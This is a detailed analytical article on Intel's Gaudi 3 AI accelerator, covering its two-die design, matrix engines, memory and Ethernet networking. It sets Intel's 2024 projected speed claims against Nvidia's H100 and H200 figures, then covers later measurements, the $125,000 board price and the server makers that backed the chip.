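# Intel's Gaudi 3 AI chip: the 2024 launch and how the market received it

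## The chip and how Intel came to sell it

Gaudi 3 is a data-centre chip for training and running AI models, which Intel announced on 9 April 2024 as a faster and cheaper alternative to Nvidia's H100. Intel (2024) projected that it would train and run large language models 50% faster than the H100 on average. The company hoped to sell $500 million worth of Gaudi chips that year. On 31 October it told investors that it would miss the target and had written down its accelerator inventory by $300 million (Gelsinger and Zinsner, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2024).

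### Nvidia's lead and the shortage

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models much faster than an ordinary processor. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, because a neural network stores its parameters as large tables of numbers and processes an input by multiplying it by one table after another. Training uses data to set the parameters. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, which for a language model consists of tokens, or pieces of text.

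*The xPU-athalon*, a survey of accelerators (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes two phases of inference that strain a chip differently. During "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. During "decode", the model writes the answer token by token, and memory speed matters more because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each step. The usual measure for both phases is throughput, in tokens per second.

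In early 2024 the standard accelerator was Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) then almost two years old. Nvidia lists it with 80 GB of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth and a power draw of up to 700 watts. The H100 owed its position as much to software as to hardware. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA, and Nvidia has tuned CUDA's kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator) for more than a decade. In the benchmark comparison *Introducing Milabench* (2024), AMD's MI300X lost to the H100 in every test, although its specifications match the H100's in low-precision arithmetic. The paper attributes the gap to less mature software. Even in *Debunking the CUDA Myth Towards GPU-based AI Systems*, their evaluation of Intel's alternative, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) call Nvidia's GPUs the de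 facto standard.

Nvidia hardware was in short supply when Gaudi 3 came out, as Smith (2024) noted in *Intel Introduces Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator*. The Next Platform's *Stacking Up Intel Gaudi Against Nvidia GPUs For AI* concluded that the accelerator with the best price for its performance is the one a buyer can actually get. On that view, any chip would sell if it did matrix arithmetic at a reasonable range of precisions and ran PyTorch, the framework in which most developers write their models. The shortage gave Intel a chance to sell Gaudi 3, though that chance depended on Nvidia hardware staying scarce.

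### From side project to main AI chip

Intel entered this market by buying Habana Labs, an Israeli chip developer, for about $2 billion in December 2019. Intel's investment arm had already put money into Habana. Habana had two products: Gaudi, a training chip which a few large cloud companies were testing as samples, and Goya, an inference chip already on sale. Intel kept Habana as an independent unit under its existing managers (Intel, 2019).

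Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced servers with up to eight first-generation Gaudi chips in December 2020. In *AWS Leverages Habana Gaudi AI Processors* (2020), Intel promised up to 40% better performance for the price than AWS's GPU servers. But the chip came to market late. TechInsights' *Habana Gaudi2 Triples Performance* placed it ahead of Nvidia's V100 and well behind the A100, the H100's predecessor. Gaudi 2 followed in 2022 with three times the cores and memory. AWS seems never to have adopted a later generation. Golden and colleagues, writing in 2026, could test only the first because AWS's public cloud had no other.

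Throughout this period, Gaudi was secondary to Intel's flagship GPU line, the Data Center GPU Max. Better known by its code name, Ponte Vecchio, the flagship powers the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. It ran hot and was expensive to make, and by mid-2024 Intel was retiring it after a handful of deals, according to The Next Platform. Intel had also cancelled the planned successor, Rialto Bridge, in favour of a later design, Falcon Shores. Gaudi 3 was Intel's only new AI accelerator in the meantime. Smith described it as a side project promoted to "a front-and-center processor", with a narrower scope than Intel's earlier flagships. It was also the last of the Gaudi line, as The Next Platform pointed out, so buyers in 2024 would be adopting a design that Intel already planned to replace.

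The table shows how the chip grew over three generations. Its sources are Smith's launch report and *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator* (Kaplan, 2024), Intel's slides from the Hot Chips conference that August.

| | Gaudi | Gaudi 2 | Gaudi 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC manufacturing process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Matrix multiplication engines | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Tensor processor cores | 8 | 24 | 64 |
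| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 2.46 TB/s | 3.7 TB/s |
| Ethernet ports | 10 × 100 Gb | 24 × 100 Gb | 24 × 200 Gb |
| Rated power, air-cooled module | 400 W | 600 W | 900 W |

### Two dies and two kinds of engine

Gaudi 3 is largely a scaled-up Gaudi 2. It has two identical dies (pieces of silicon), which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on its 5 nm process. According to Intel's technical paper on the design (2025), a fast link joins the dies, and software treats them as a single chip. At launch Intel gave no figures for the link's bandwidth or delay, so outsiders had to take the "single chip" claim on trust.

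The chip has two kinds of computing engine, split evenly between its dies. Eight matrix multiplication engines (MMEs) handle every operation that software can express as matrix multiplication. Sixty-four tensor processor cores (TPCs) do the rest: adding one layer's output to another's, rescaling numbers, and computing functions such as softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions that sum to one. Kaplan describes the MME as "configurable, not programmable". The TPC runs programs written in a version of C and processes 256 bytes of data at a time.

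An MME is a grid of 256 rows by 256 columns of multiply-and-add units, 65,536 in all. When the grid multiplies matrix A by matrix B, each unit computes one entry of the result by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and summing the products. In each clock cycle, the grid receives 256 numbers from A, one per row of the grid, and 256 numbers from B, one per column. Every unit multiplies the number for its row by the number for its column and adds the product to its running total. If the rows of A are 1,000 numbers long, the grid holds a finished 256 by 256 block of the result after about 1,000 cycles.

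The attraction of a large grid is that each incoming number gets used 256 times. In general a grid of n by n units needs 2n numbers per cycle to do n² multiplications, so the input per multiplication is 2/n, and it shrinks as the grid grows. Intel works this through for FP8, a number format that takes one byte. (BF16, the other common format, takes two; fewer bits save memory and, on most chips, time.)

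- One 256 by 256 grid takes in 256 + 256 = 512 bytes per cycle.
- A 16 by 16 grid takes in 16 + 16 = 32 bytes. It needs 255 companions to match the large grid's arithmetic, and together the 256 of them take in 8,192 bytes.

That is 16 times as much data for the same work, and moving data takes energy. However, the small grids Intel uses to represent a GPU are only a rough approximation. The H100 spreads its matrix work over many units, 528 "tensor cores" according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, but Nvidia has not disclosed how they work inside. The saving also applies to traffic between the engines and the nearest on-chip storage, so the chip does not necessarily read 16 times less from main memory.

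Intel also concludes that the large grid is easier to keep busy. It says in its paper that a GPU needs matrices about 3,000 numbers on a side to reach 80% of its peak speed, while Gaudi 3 reaches 100% at around 1,000. Independent measurements on the older Gaudi 2 support the general claim but not Intel's figures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, ran square FP8 multiplications on a Gaudi 2 and an H100. With 1,000 numbers on a side, the Gaudi 2 reached 42.5% of its peak and the H100 only 11%, so the Gaudi 2 finished first despite having less than half the H100's rated speed. At 4,000, the figures were 94.5% and 58.7%, and the H100 was faster because of its higher peak. Gaudi 2 also did better on the long, thin matrices that dominate the decode phase.

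A chip's peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, measured in trillions (TFLOPS). Real programs do not reach it. Intel gave Gaudi 3's peak as 1,835 TFLOPS in 2024 and as 1,678 in the 2025 edition of its paper. Nvidia can quote a doubled peak for its chips because they support sparsity, a hardware feature that skips zeros in suitably arranged data. Gaudi chips do not have this feature.

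### Why so much rests on the software

A program called the graph compiler has to schedule work between the MMEs and TPCs. Intel's paper gives the example of a matrix multiplication in a language model, followed by an addition and a rescaling step. Without optimisation, the MMEs finish the whole multiplication while the TPCs sit idle. The result is usually too big for the 96 MB of fast storage on the chip, so part of it spills into main memory. The TPCs then read it back, after a delay of one or two microseconds, to do the addition, and repeat the process for the rescaling while the MMEs sit idle.

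Intel's software fuses the addition and the rescaling into one kernel, which removes a round trip through memory. The compiler then cuts the multiplication into slices, four in Intel's example. As soon as the MMEs have written the first slice to on-chip storage, the TPCs start on it while the MMEs go on to the second.

If the MMEs need time M and the TPCs need time T, running one after the other takes M + T. Splitting the work into s equal slices lets them overlap, so the total is the longer time plus 1/s of the shorter, ignoring delays. When both need 1 millisecond, four slices cut the total from 2 milliseconds to 1.25. Thinner slices would save more time, but each slice must be large enough to keep the engines fully occupied, as well as small enough to fit in on-chip storage. The compiler must balance these limits for every model. It also determines how to divide each multiplication among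 the eight MMEs. Kim and colleagues describe how, on Gaudi 2, it reshapes the grids to suit the matrices.

So a poor schedule leaves half the chip idle, and a slow or missing TPC kernel delays the MMEs however fast they are. Softmax is the clearest example. Nvidia's GPUs have separate circuits for the exponentials that softmax requires, and these run while the tensor cores multiply. Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 have no such circuits, so the TPCs do this work. Their combined BF16 peak on Gaudi 3 is 28.7 TFLOPS, against 133.8 for the H100's general-purpose cores. The amount of softmax work grows with the length of the text, and Kim and colleagues say this is why Gaudi 2's advantage in decoding fades on long sequences. Gaudi 2 has a look-up table that might have eased the problem, but Intel's software did not let programmers use it.

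Kernels for the TPCs come from Habana's library, from the automatic fusing step, or from customers who write them. *Introducing Milabench* describes Intel's strategy as targeted, with Intel hand-optimising the applications in greatest demand while AMD tried to imitate CUDA as a whole. I expect Intel's approach to suit a company running a popular open model much better than one running its own unusual model.

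### Memory

Gaudi 3 has 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 80 GB on the H100. HBM sits in stacks beside the processor and holds the model while it runs. More memory can let a chip serve more users at once. Reading all the parameters to produce one token for one user is wasteful, so operators group requests into a batch and read the parameters once for all of them. But each request also needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which takes up memory until the request finishes. The memory left after loading the parameters therefore limits the size of the batch.

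Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which fill about 70 GB in FP8. That leaves some 10 GB for caches on an H100 and 58 GB on a Gaudi 3. Kaplan reports a similar effect between Intel's own generations. With short prompts and long answers, one Gaudi 3 handled 164 requests at a time on this model, compared with 88 on one Gaudi 2. Throughput rose from 1,126 to 3,218 tokens per second, nearly threefold, although memory bandwidth rose by only half. Some of that gain must come from the extra engines, but Intel also expects larger gains on large models than on small ones and attributes the difference to memory capacity.

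Gaudi 3 uses the same old type of memory as Gaudi 2, HBM2e, which Smith found "oddly outdated". According to Nvidia, the H100 was the first GPU with the newer HBM3. Intel made up for the slower memory by using more stacks of it: Gaudi 3 gets 3.7 TB/s from eight stacks, about 0.46 TB/s each, while the H100 gets 3.35 TB/s from five, or 0.67 TB/s each. Gaudi 3 has more memory than the H100 but less than Nvidia's next model, the H200, which has 141 GB.

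### Networking, power and the two versions

Large models need more than one chip, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia links the GPUs in a server through its own connection, NVLink. Intel uses ordinary Ethernet instead, with 24 ports of 200 gigabits per second each built into every Gaudi 3.

Intel sells the chips to server makers (original equipment manufacturers, or OEMs, such as Dell) eight at a time on a universal baseboard. Each chip has 24 ports, with three connected to each of the other seven chips and the remaining three leading out of the server. The chips therefore need no switch inside the server, but the direct link between any two is limited to three ports, or 600 gigabits per second each way. Customers can connect servers to each other with standard Ethernet switches, and Intel's paper describes a design for a cluster of 512 servers and 4,096 chips that does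 this. Intel presented this as a way to avoid depending on a single supplier's network, aiming the argument at companies that did not want to invest in InfiniBand, the specialised network common in Nvidia clusters.

The standard module draws up to 900 watts with air cooling, 200 more than the H100. Actual power use can be well below the rating. In the matrix tests by Kim and colleagues, Gaudi 2 never drew more than 490 of its rated 600 watts, while the H100 drew 690 of its 700 on all but the smallest matrices.

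For customers without servers built around such modules, Intel added a card that fits a PCIe expansion slot, the first in the Gaudi line. The card has the same memory and rated peak speed as the modules, but its power is limited to 600 watts, and Smith expected it to be notably slower under sustained load. A bridging board can connect four cards, which must use the host machine's network adapter to reach other servers.

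## April to September 2024: the speed claims against Nvidia's H100

Intel introduced Gaudi 3 on 9 April 2024 at Intel Vision, its annual customer conference. It projected that the chip would, on average, train models 50% faster than the H100, deliver 50% more inference throughput and be 40% more power-efficient at inference. It also projected that inference would be 30% faster on average than on the newer H200. The training average covered two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion). The inference averages covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B, another open model.

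By the formal launch on 24 September, Intel's main speed claim had shrunk to "up to 20 percent" more throughput than the H100 on a single model. The April averages depended heavily on a few extreme results, and Gaudi 3 fell short of Intel's projections once Intel could measure it.

### Projections beside Nvidia's own figures

Intel compared projected speeds for Gaudi 3 with the H100 and H200 speeds that Nvidia had posted online as of 28 March 2024. It did not test the chips side by side. For each model, Nvidia's inference tables covered the four combinations of a 128- or 2,048-token prompt with a 128- or 2,048-token answer. Intel projected Gaudi 3's throughput for the same combinations on the same number of chips.

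Smith gave Intel credit for using Nvidia's own figures. A company that tests a rival's chip itself can pick unflattering settings or fail to tune unfamiliar software, and using Nvidia's figures ruled out both. All 24 of Intel's H100 and H200 inference figures match Nvidia's tables once Nvidia's per-GPU numbers are multiplied by the number of GPUs.

But Nvidia warned that its figures should not be read as peak performance, and offered them as reference points for users checking their own installations. They also went out of date quickly. For Llama 2 70B with 2,048 tokens in and out, Nvidia's figure for the H100 rose from 547 to 1,020 tokens per second per GPU between two releases of its inference software.

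The Gaudi 3 numbers had the opposite bias. Intel calculated them on the assumption that its compiler and kernels would perform as planned on a chip that customers were only starting to sample. Smith also doubted that Intel had 8,192 Gaudi 3s "sitting around", the number in the largest cluster in its training claims. Intel was therefore comparing projections it had yet to achieve with measured H100 results that Nvidia could improve.

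### Where the 50% came from

The inference claim is based on twelve comparisons in Intel's April technical paper. The ratios below come from the paper's throughput figures, which are total tokens per second across all the chips.

| Model and number of chips | Tokens in / out | H100, published | Gaudi 3, projected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 | 128 / 128 | 20,241 | 21,201 | 1.05 |
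| Llama 2 7B, 1 | 128 / 2,048 | 6,922 | 7,934 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 | 2,048 / 128 | 2,170 | 2,002 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 | 2,048 / 2,048 | 2,816 | 3,168 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 | 128 / 128 | 6,538 | 5,794 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 70B, 4 | 128 / 2,048 | 10,872 | 16,128 | 1.48 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 | 2,048 / 128 | 694 | 655 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 | 2,048 / 2,048 | 2,040 | 3,382 | 1.66 |
| Falcon 180B, 4 | 128 / 128 | 4,192 | 5,111 | 1.22 |
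| Falcon 180B, 8 | 128 / 2,048 | 6,688 | 17,798 | 2.66 |
| Falcon 180B, 4 | 2,048 / 128 | 456 | 507 | 1.11 |
| Falcon 180B, 4 | 2,048 / 2,048 | 1,000 | 4,047 | 4.05 |

The ratios average 1.5, as Intel said, but their median is 1.1, and without the two largest Falcon ratios the average falls to about 1.15. A plain average of ratios also overstates the speed of the chip in the numerator. If one chip is twice as fast as another in one test and half as fast in a second, its average is 1.25, although the two chips are even. The geometric mean, which avoids this problem, is 1.35.

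Nearly all of the projected advantage comes from long answers. In the six rows with 128 tokens out, the average ratio is 1.02, and in the six with 2,048 it is 2.02. The specifications account for much of this pattern:

- **Long prompt, short answer.** Prefill dominates, so arithmetic speed matters most. Gaudi 3's rated FP8 peak was 93% of the H100's, leaving sparsity aside, and the two Llama ratios are 0.92 and 0.94.
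- **Long answer, small model.** Decode dominates, so memory bandwidth matters most. Gaudi 3 has 1.10 times the H100's bandwidth, and the Llama 2 7B ratios are 1.15 and 1.13.
- **Long answer, large model.** Memory capacity matters as well, because the caches grow with the answers. Intel assumed that Gaudi 3 would handle two to four times as many Llama 2 70B requests at once as Nvidia's figures used.

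Intel attributes its gains over the H100 partly to this extra capacity, along with memory bandwidth and a more efficient architecture. Capacity only partly explains the most extreme ratio, which is for Falcon 180B with 2,048 tokens in and out. Falcon's parameters fill about 180 GB in FP8. That leaves 140 GB of the 320 GB on four H100s for caches and working memory, and 332 GB of the 512 GB on four Gaudi 3s. The Gaudi 3s have 2.4 times as much room left, yet Intel assumed a batch of 512 requests against Nvidia's 64, eight times as many.

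Intel also projected a ratio of 3.8 against the H200 on the same test. The H200 has more memory than Gaudi 3, so memory capacity cannot explain the gap. Nvidia had run the H200 with the same batch size of 64 as the H100. The large ratio therefore reflects Nvidia's choice of batch size more than any limit of its hardware.

Bigger batches also slow each user's answer, which total throughput doesn't show. In that Falcon test, Gaudi 3's projected 4,047 tokens per second come to about 8 per request, while the H100's 1,000 come to about 16. The Gaudi 3 server would produce four times as much text in total, but each user would wait roughly twice as long for an answer.

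The other outlier, Falcon with short prompts and long answers, is harder to explain. Intel projected a ratio of 2.3 against the H200 with the same number of chips and batch size of 1,024. Either Nvidia's software was handling Falcon poorly or Intel's projection was too high.

### The H200 and power averages

The 30% claim against the H200 has the same weakness. The average of its twelve ratios is 1.3 but the median is 1.0, and without the two Falcon outliers the average drops to 0.96. Intel's own projections had the H200 ahead in six of the eight Llama tests. According to CRN Australia's *Intel's Gaudi 3 AI Chip Targets Nvidia H100, H200*, Intel also described Gaudi 3's inference as similar to the H200's and better in some cases, which is a fairer summary of the table than "30% faster".

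The power claim looks even weaker. Intel divided throughput per chip by watts in eleven of the twelve H100 tests, and got an average Gaudi 3-to-H100 ratio of 1.4 and a median of 1.2. But ten of the eleven H100 throughputs it used here are lower than those in its speed comparison. For Llama 2 70B with 2,048 tokens in and out, Intel credited the H100 with 2,040 tokens per second when comparing speed and 1,135 when comparing efficiency. The batch sizes in the power table match those Nvidia had published for an earlier software release, so Intel apparently based its H100 power figures on an outdated setup.

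Intel listed Gaudi 3 as 2.2 times as efficient as the H100 on that test. With the newer H100 throughput and the same 509 watts, the ratio would be about 1.2. The faster run probably drew more power, but even at the H100's full 700 watts the ratio would be about 1.7.

### Training

For training, Intel compared tokens per second on the two Llama models and total time on GPT-3. It projected 156,000 tokens per second for Llama 2 7B on eight chips and 175,000 for Llama 2 13B on sixteen. Nvidia's figure was 102,000 for both.

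Intel attributed this lead mainly to memory. Training runs a model forwards to get its output, then works backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a chip that runs short of memory has to discard some of those results and recompute them. Intel expected Gaudi 3's 128 GB of memory to make this unnecessary.

For GPT-3, Intel expected to avoid pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers of the model and each passes its results to the next. It said the H100 needed pipeline parallelism because it had less memory, and that the overhead grew with the number of chips.

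| Chips training GPT-3 | H100, minutes | Gaudi 3, projected minutes | Ratio Intel printed | Ratio from the times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 58.3 | 46.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4,096 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 8,192 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.71 |

The times in the last row don't match its ratio, since 6.0 divided by 3.5 is 1.7. The mistake may be in the time, because Jon Peddie Research reported that Intel was still claiming a 40% advantage for 8,192 chips in June, which would imply about 4.3 minutes instead of 3.5. The overall average of 50% holds either way. In June Intel also claimed 15% higher training throughput on Llama 2 70B for a smaller cluster of 64 chips.

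The Llama projections were far too high. With release 1.18 of its software, completed that autumn, Intel measured 99,225 tokens per second on Llama 2 7B and 89,946 on Llama 2 13B. These speeds were 64% and 51% of the projections, and 3% and 12% below the H100 figures Intel had used in April.

Intel's description of the test system names Gaudi 2 rather than Gaudi 3. This is probably a copying error, because Intel's separate results for Gaudi 2 are much lower (70,523 and 59,397), even though they come from a later software release.

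### What Intel measured in August and September

The first inference measurements came in August at the Hot Chips conference. Intel labelled them intermediate results, from a development version of the software that preceded release 1.18. Five of the tests match April projections. For two of those five, the April paper compared Gaudi 3 only with the H200.

| Test (tokens in / out) | Gaudi 3, projected in April | Gaudi 3, measured in August | Nvidia's figure, as cited in April |
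| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 chip (128 / 2,048) | 7,934 | 6,574 | H100: 6,922 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1 chip (2,048 / 2,048) | 3,168 | 2,427 | H100: 2,816 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 chips (2,048 / 2,048) | 3,382 | 2,550 | H100: 2,040 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 chips (128 / 2,048) | 6,947 | 6,225 | H200: 8,016 |
| Llama 2 70B, 1 chip (2,048 / 2,048) | 1,662 | 1,160 | H200: 1,461 |

Gaudi 3 reached between 70% and 90% of its projected speed. On the small model, it was 5% slower than the H100 in one test and 14% slower in the other, despite a projected lead in both. On Llama 2 70B, it was 25% faster than the H100, compared with a projected 66%. All five tests involved long answers, the kind of work on which Intel had expected Gaudi 3 to do best.

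Part of the shortfall seems to come from memory use. Gaudi 3 came closest to its projected speed in the test where Intel ran the full planned batch of 512 requests, and fell furthest below it in the test where Intel had planned for 96 requests but ran 60. Unfinished software may have taken up memory that Intel had allotted to caches in its projections. If so, later software releases could recover some of the speed.

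At the September launch, Intel (2024) claimed up to 20% more throughput than the H100 on Llama 2 70B, along with twice the performance for the price. Intel's *Performance Index*, which records the basis for the company's marketing claims, lists a ratio of 1.19, measured on 9 September using two chips with 128 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. On Llama 3 8B, a newer, smaller model, the ratio was 1.09 using one chip and the same input and output lengths. The H100 speeds again came from Nvidia's published tables.

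This claim is much narrower than April's, covering only inference with short prompts and long answers, but it is better supported because it is based on working hardware. That month Intel also revised its technical paper, removing the H100 and H200 tables and promising to publish measured results with each software release.

In its October measurements, Intel recorded Gaudi 3 at 0.67 to 0.93 times the H200's speed in eight tests on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. The average was 0.77, or 23% slower than the H200, whereas in April Intel had projected that Gaudi 3 would be 30% faster. The two averages cover different sets of models, because the October tests left out Falcon, which had produced the extreme ratios in April.

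### The peak figure and the "slower than H100" headlines

Some press coverage of the September launch contradicted Intel's speed claims. Tom's Hardware's *Intel launches Gaudi 3 accelerator for AI* (2024) described the chip in its headline as "slower than Nvidia's H100", and TweakTown's *Intel's new Gaudi 3 AI accelerator launched* had a similar headline. Both articles compared theoretical peak speeds.

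Gaudi 3's peak is easy to reconstruct from its eight matrix engines of 65,536 units each. The multiplication and the addition that a unit does in each clock cycle count as two operations:

8 × 65,536 × 2 = 1,048,576 operations per cycle

Multiplying this by the clock speed gives the peak. Intel did not disclose the clock speed at launch, but 1.75 billion cycles per second (1.75 GHz) gives exactly the 1,835 TFLOPS it quoted in 2024. Intel's figure for the programmable cores suggests the same speed. Each of the 64 cores processes 256 bytes at a time, or 128 numbers in BF16, and 64 × 128 × 2 operations per cycle at 1.75 GHz come to the 28.7 TFLOPS that Intel lists for them.

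In March 2025, Intel lowered the matrix peak to 1,678 TFLOPS, which corresponds to 1.6 GHz. Both clock speeds are inferred arithmetically. Intel's revised paper gives no reason for the change, and the product presentation *Bringing Choice to Gen AI with Performance, Scalability, and Efficiency* (Intel, 2025) only labels the new figure a "projected maximum".

Intel did not change the peaks for the programmable cores and the less common matrix formats, which still fit 1.75 GHz. Intel also kept the figure of 1.8 quadrillion operations per second in the paper's introduction. The engines may slow down only for the most demanding FP8 and BF16 work, or Intel may not have updated every figure. Power could explain a lower clock, since the same revision cut the limit for liquid-cooled modules from 1,200 watts to 900, but Intel does not connect the two changes.

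How Gaudi 3 compares with the H100 depends on the number format and on whether Nvidia's figure includes sparsity. These are the peaks in TFLOPS:

| Format | Gaudi 3, 2024 figure | Gaudi 3, 2025 figure | H100 | H100 with sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 | 1,835 | 1,678 | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| BF16 | 1,835 | 1,678 | 989 | 1,979 |

With sparsity, the H100 appears more than twice as fast as Gaudi 3 in FP8. But most models need extra preparation to benefit from sparsity, so the peak without it is the better guide for a model used as released. *Intel Gaudi's third and final hurrah is an AI accelerator* (2024) made this point in April, noting that the real FP8 gap was only 144 TFLOPS, or 7%. Intel's later revision widened the gap to 15%.

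In BF16, the H100 runs at half its FP8 speed, while Gaudi 3 runs at the same speed in both formats, so even the revised figure puts Gaudi 3 70% ahead. The claim that Gaudi 3 was "slower than the H100" was therefore correct for peak FP8 speed but not for peak BF16 speed without sparsity. It also oversimplified how the chips compare at running language models, since Gaudi 3 had a measured lead on Llama 2 70B. Tom's Hardware itself cautioned that real-world performance remained to be seen.

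Intel's benchmark comparisons did little to show Gaudi 3's BF16 advantage, because the inference and training figures it compared with the H100's in April were for FP8, where Gaudi 3 had no lead in peak speed.

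## June to October 2024: the price, the servers and the missed $500 million target

At the Computex trade show in Taipei on 4 June 2024, Intel listed a universal baseboard with eight Gaudi 3 chips at $125,000 and one with eight Gaudi 2 chips at $65,000 (Intel, 2024). It estimated that the Gaudi 3 board cost two-thirds as much as comparable competing platforms, and the Gaudi 2 board one-third as much. Gaudi 3 was cheaper than its competitors under most assumptions, and ten server makers backed it. Intel still missed its $500 million sales target, and its charges for Gaudi inventory that year were nearly twice that amount.

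### Why Intel published a price

Chipmakers routinely publish prices for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside accelerators, but not for the accelerators themselves. Nvidia and AMD kept their accelerator prices private, as Intel had until then. Anil Nanduri, the head of Intel's AI acceleration office, explained the change in CRN's *Intel Reveals 8-Chip Gaudi 3 Platform Price, Upending Industry Norm Of Secrecy* (2024). He said startups are often unfamiliar with how companies buy this hardware, and a public price would help them plan.

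The Next Platform argued that Intel had a more pressing motive, because it needed Gaudi sales to help pay for Falcon Shores, the planned successor, and had to show that Gaudi 3 was good value. Both explanations can be true, since a low price attracts only buyers who know about it.

Server makers buy the baseboard and set their own prices for finished systems. Intel described its published figures as "for modeling purposes only" and told customers to ask a server maker for a final price.

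### What "two-thirds the cost" assumes

Nvidia publishes no prices, so Intel had to estimate the cost of Nvidia's eight-GPU board. If Intel's price of $125,000 for eight Gaudi 3 chips is two-thirds of that cost, the Nvidia board costs $187,500, or about $23,400 per H100. One Gaudi 3 costs $15,625.

The estimate did not exaggerate Intel's discount. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the board's price at $200,000 in a 2023 keynote, in which case Gaudi 3 would cost about 62% as much. Shilov (2024), in *Intel's Gaudi 3 will cost half the price of Nvidia's H100*, arrived at a bigger discount by comparing Intel's price per chip with the $30,000 or more that a single H100 card cost at retail. But that compares a bulk price with a retail one, and as Shilov noted, the card is slower than the H100 modules on Nvidia's eight-GPU board.

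Intel claimed that Gaudi 3 offered 2.3 times the H100's inference throughput and 1.9 times its training throughput per dollar. CRN attributed these ratios to testing by Intel, but the Gaudi 3 speeds behind them were projections.

The inference figure can be reproduced by multiplying the price ratio (187,500 / 125,000 = 1.5) by April's average speed ratio, also 1.5, which gives a value ratio of 2.25. Two extreme results for the Falcon model had pushed up April's average, so they push up the value ratio too. With the median speed ratio of 1.1, the value ratio falls to 1.65.

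The training figure of 1.9 is harder to explain. Dividing it by the price ratio of 1.5 gives a speed ratio of only about 1.27, although Intel had claimed 1.5 in April. The Next Platform says the figure is based on the three models that Intel had averaged in April, but those would have given 2.25 again. Intel's two training claims from June, a 40% advantage on GPT-3 and 15% on Llama 2 70B, fit much better. They average to a speed ratio of 1.275, which gives 1.91 when multiplied by the price ratio. Intel probably used these two, in which case it had cut the average training advantage it claimed from 50% to 27.5% within two months.

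For inference, by contrast, Intel evidently left its newest speed claim out of the value calculation. In the same June announcement, it projected that Gaudi 3 would be "an average of up to 2x" faster than the H100 on models such as Llama 70B and Mistral 7B. At Intel's price ratio, a twofold speed advantage would have raised the value claim from 2.3 to 3.

### The price of a whole server

The Next Platform estimated that a complete server with two CPUs, 2 TB of main memory and flash storage would cost $275,000 with Gaudi 3 and $375,000 with the H100. The parts other than the accelerator board account for $150,000 of the Gaudi 3 server and $175,000 of the Nvidia one, which also needs InfiniBand cards because its GPUs lack Gaudi's built-in Ethernet ports.

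The saving rises from $75,000 on the board to $100,000 on the server, but falls from 37.5% to 27% of the price because most of the added parts cost the same whichever accelerator the buyer chooses.

The Next Platform judged value by peak speed in 16-bit formats without sparsity, and found Gaudi 3 ahead by 2.9 times for the board and 2.5 times for the server. That is the comparison that suits Gaudi 3 best. It also relies on the peak that Intel lowered in 2025, and with the lower figure the server ratio drops to about 2.3. Speeds on actual models give smaller advantages:

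| Speed relative to the H100 | Basis | Value at Intel's board prices | Value at The Next Platform's server prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 | Inference, April average (projected) | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| 1.10 | Inference, April median (projected) | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| 1.19 | Inference, Llama 2 70B (measured, September) | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 0.88 | Training, Llama 2 13B (measured, autumn) | 1.32 | 1.20 |

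Even in the last row, where Gaudi 3 is slower than the H100, it does more work per dollar of purchase price. At these server prices, it needs only 73% of the H100's speed to match it on that measure, and it was faster than that in all of Intel's H100 comparisons, projected or measured. The extra electricity adds little to the cost. Eight Gaudi 3s are rated at 1.6 kilowatts more than eight H100s, which would cost about $1,400 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling.

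Labour could matter much more. A company moving from Nvidia has to adapt its software to Gaudi and retest it, and the $100,000 saved on one server might not pay an engineer for a year. A company buying a hundred servers would save $10 million and could afford a team. So the discount was worth least to small buyers, including the startups that Nanduri had in mind. The largest buyers, cloud companies such as AWS and Google, could use accelerators they design themselves, without paying a chipmaker's markup. Shilov thought Intel would find those chips especially hard to compete with.

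### Ten server makers, few known buyers

Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro had signed up to sell Gaudi 3 systems by the April announcement. At Computex, Intel added Asus, Foxconn, Gigabyte, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron. The ten include several of the world's biggest server manufacturers, so buyers could expect to get Gaudi 3 from a familiar supplier.

Intel announced no order volumes when it named the ten server makers. A maker can support the chip by designing a machine around Intel's standard board and adding that machine to its catalogue, and it need not buy many boards until its own customers ask for them.

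The customers Intel cited are also weak evidence of sales. In April 2024, Intel's chief executive, Gelsinger, and chief financial officer, Zinsner, told investors that the South Korean internet company NAVER, the German engineering group Bosch and the Swiss drug maker Roche had appeared at the Gaudi 3 announcement. They said the companies were benefiting from "Intel solutions", which could mean Xeon CPUs as easily as Gaudi. They also named the AI company Seekr as the biggest customer so far of Intel's cloud service, where customers rent the hardware instead of buying it.

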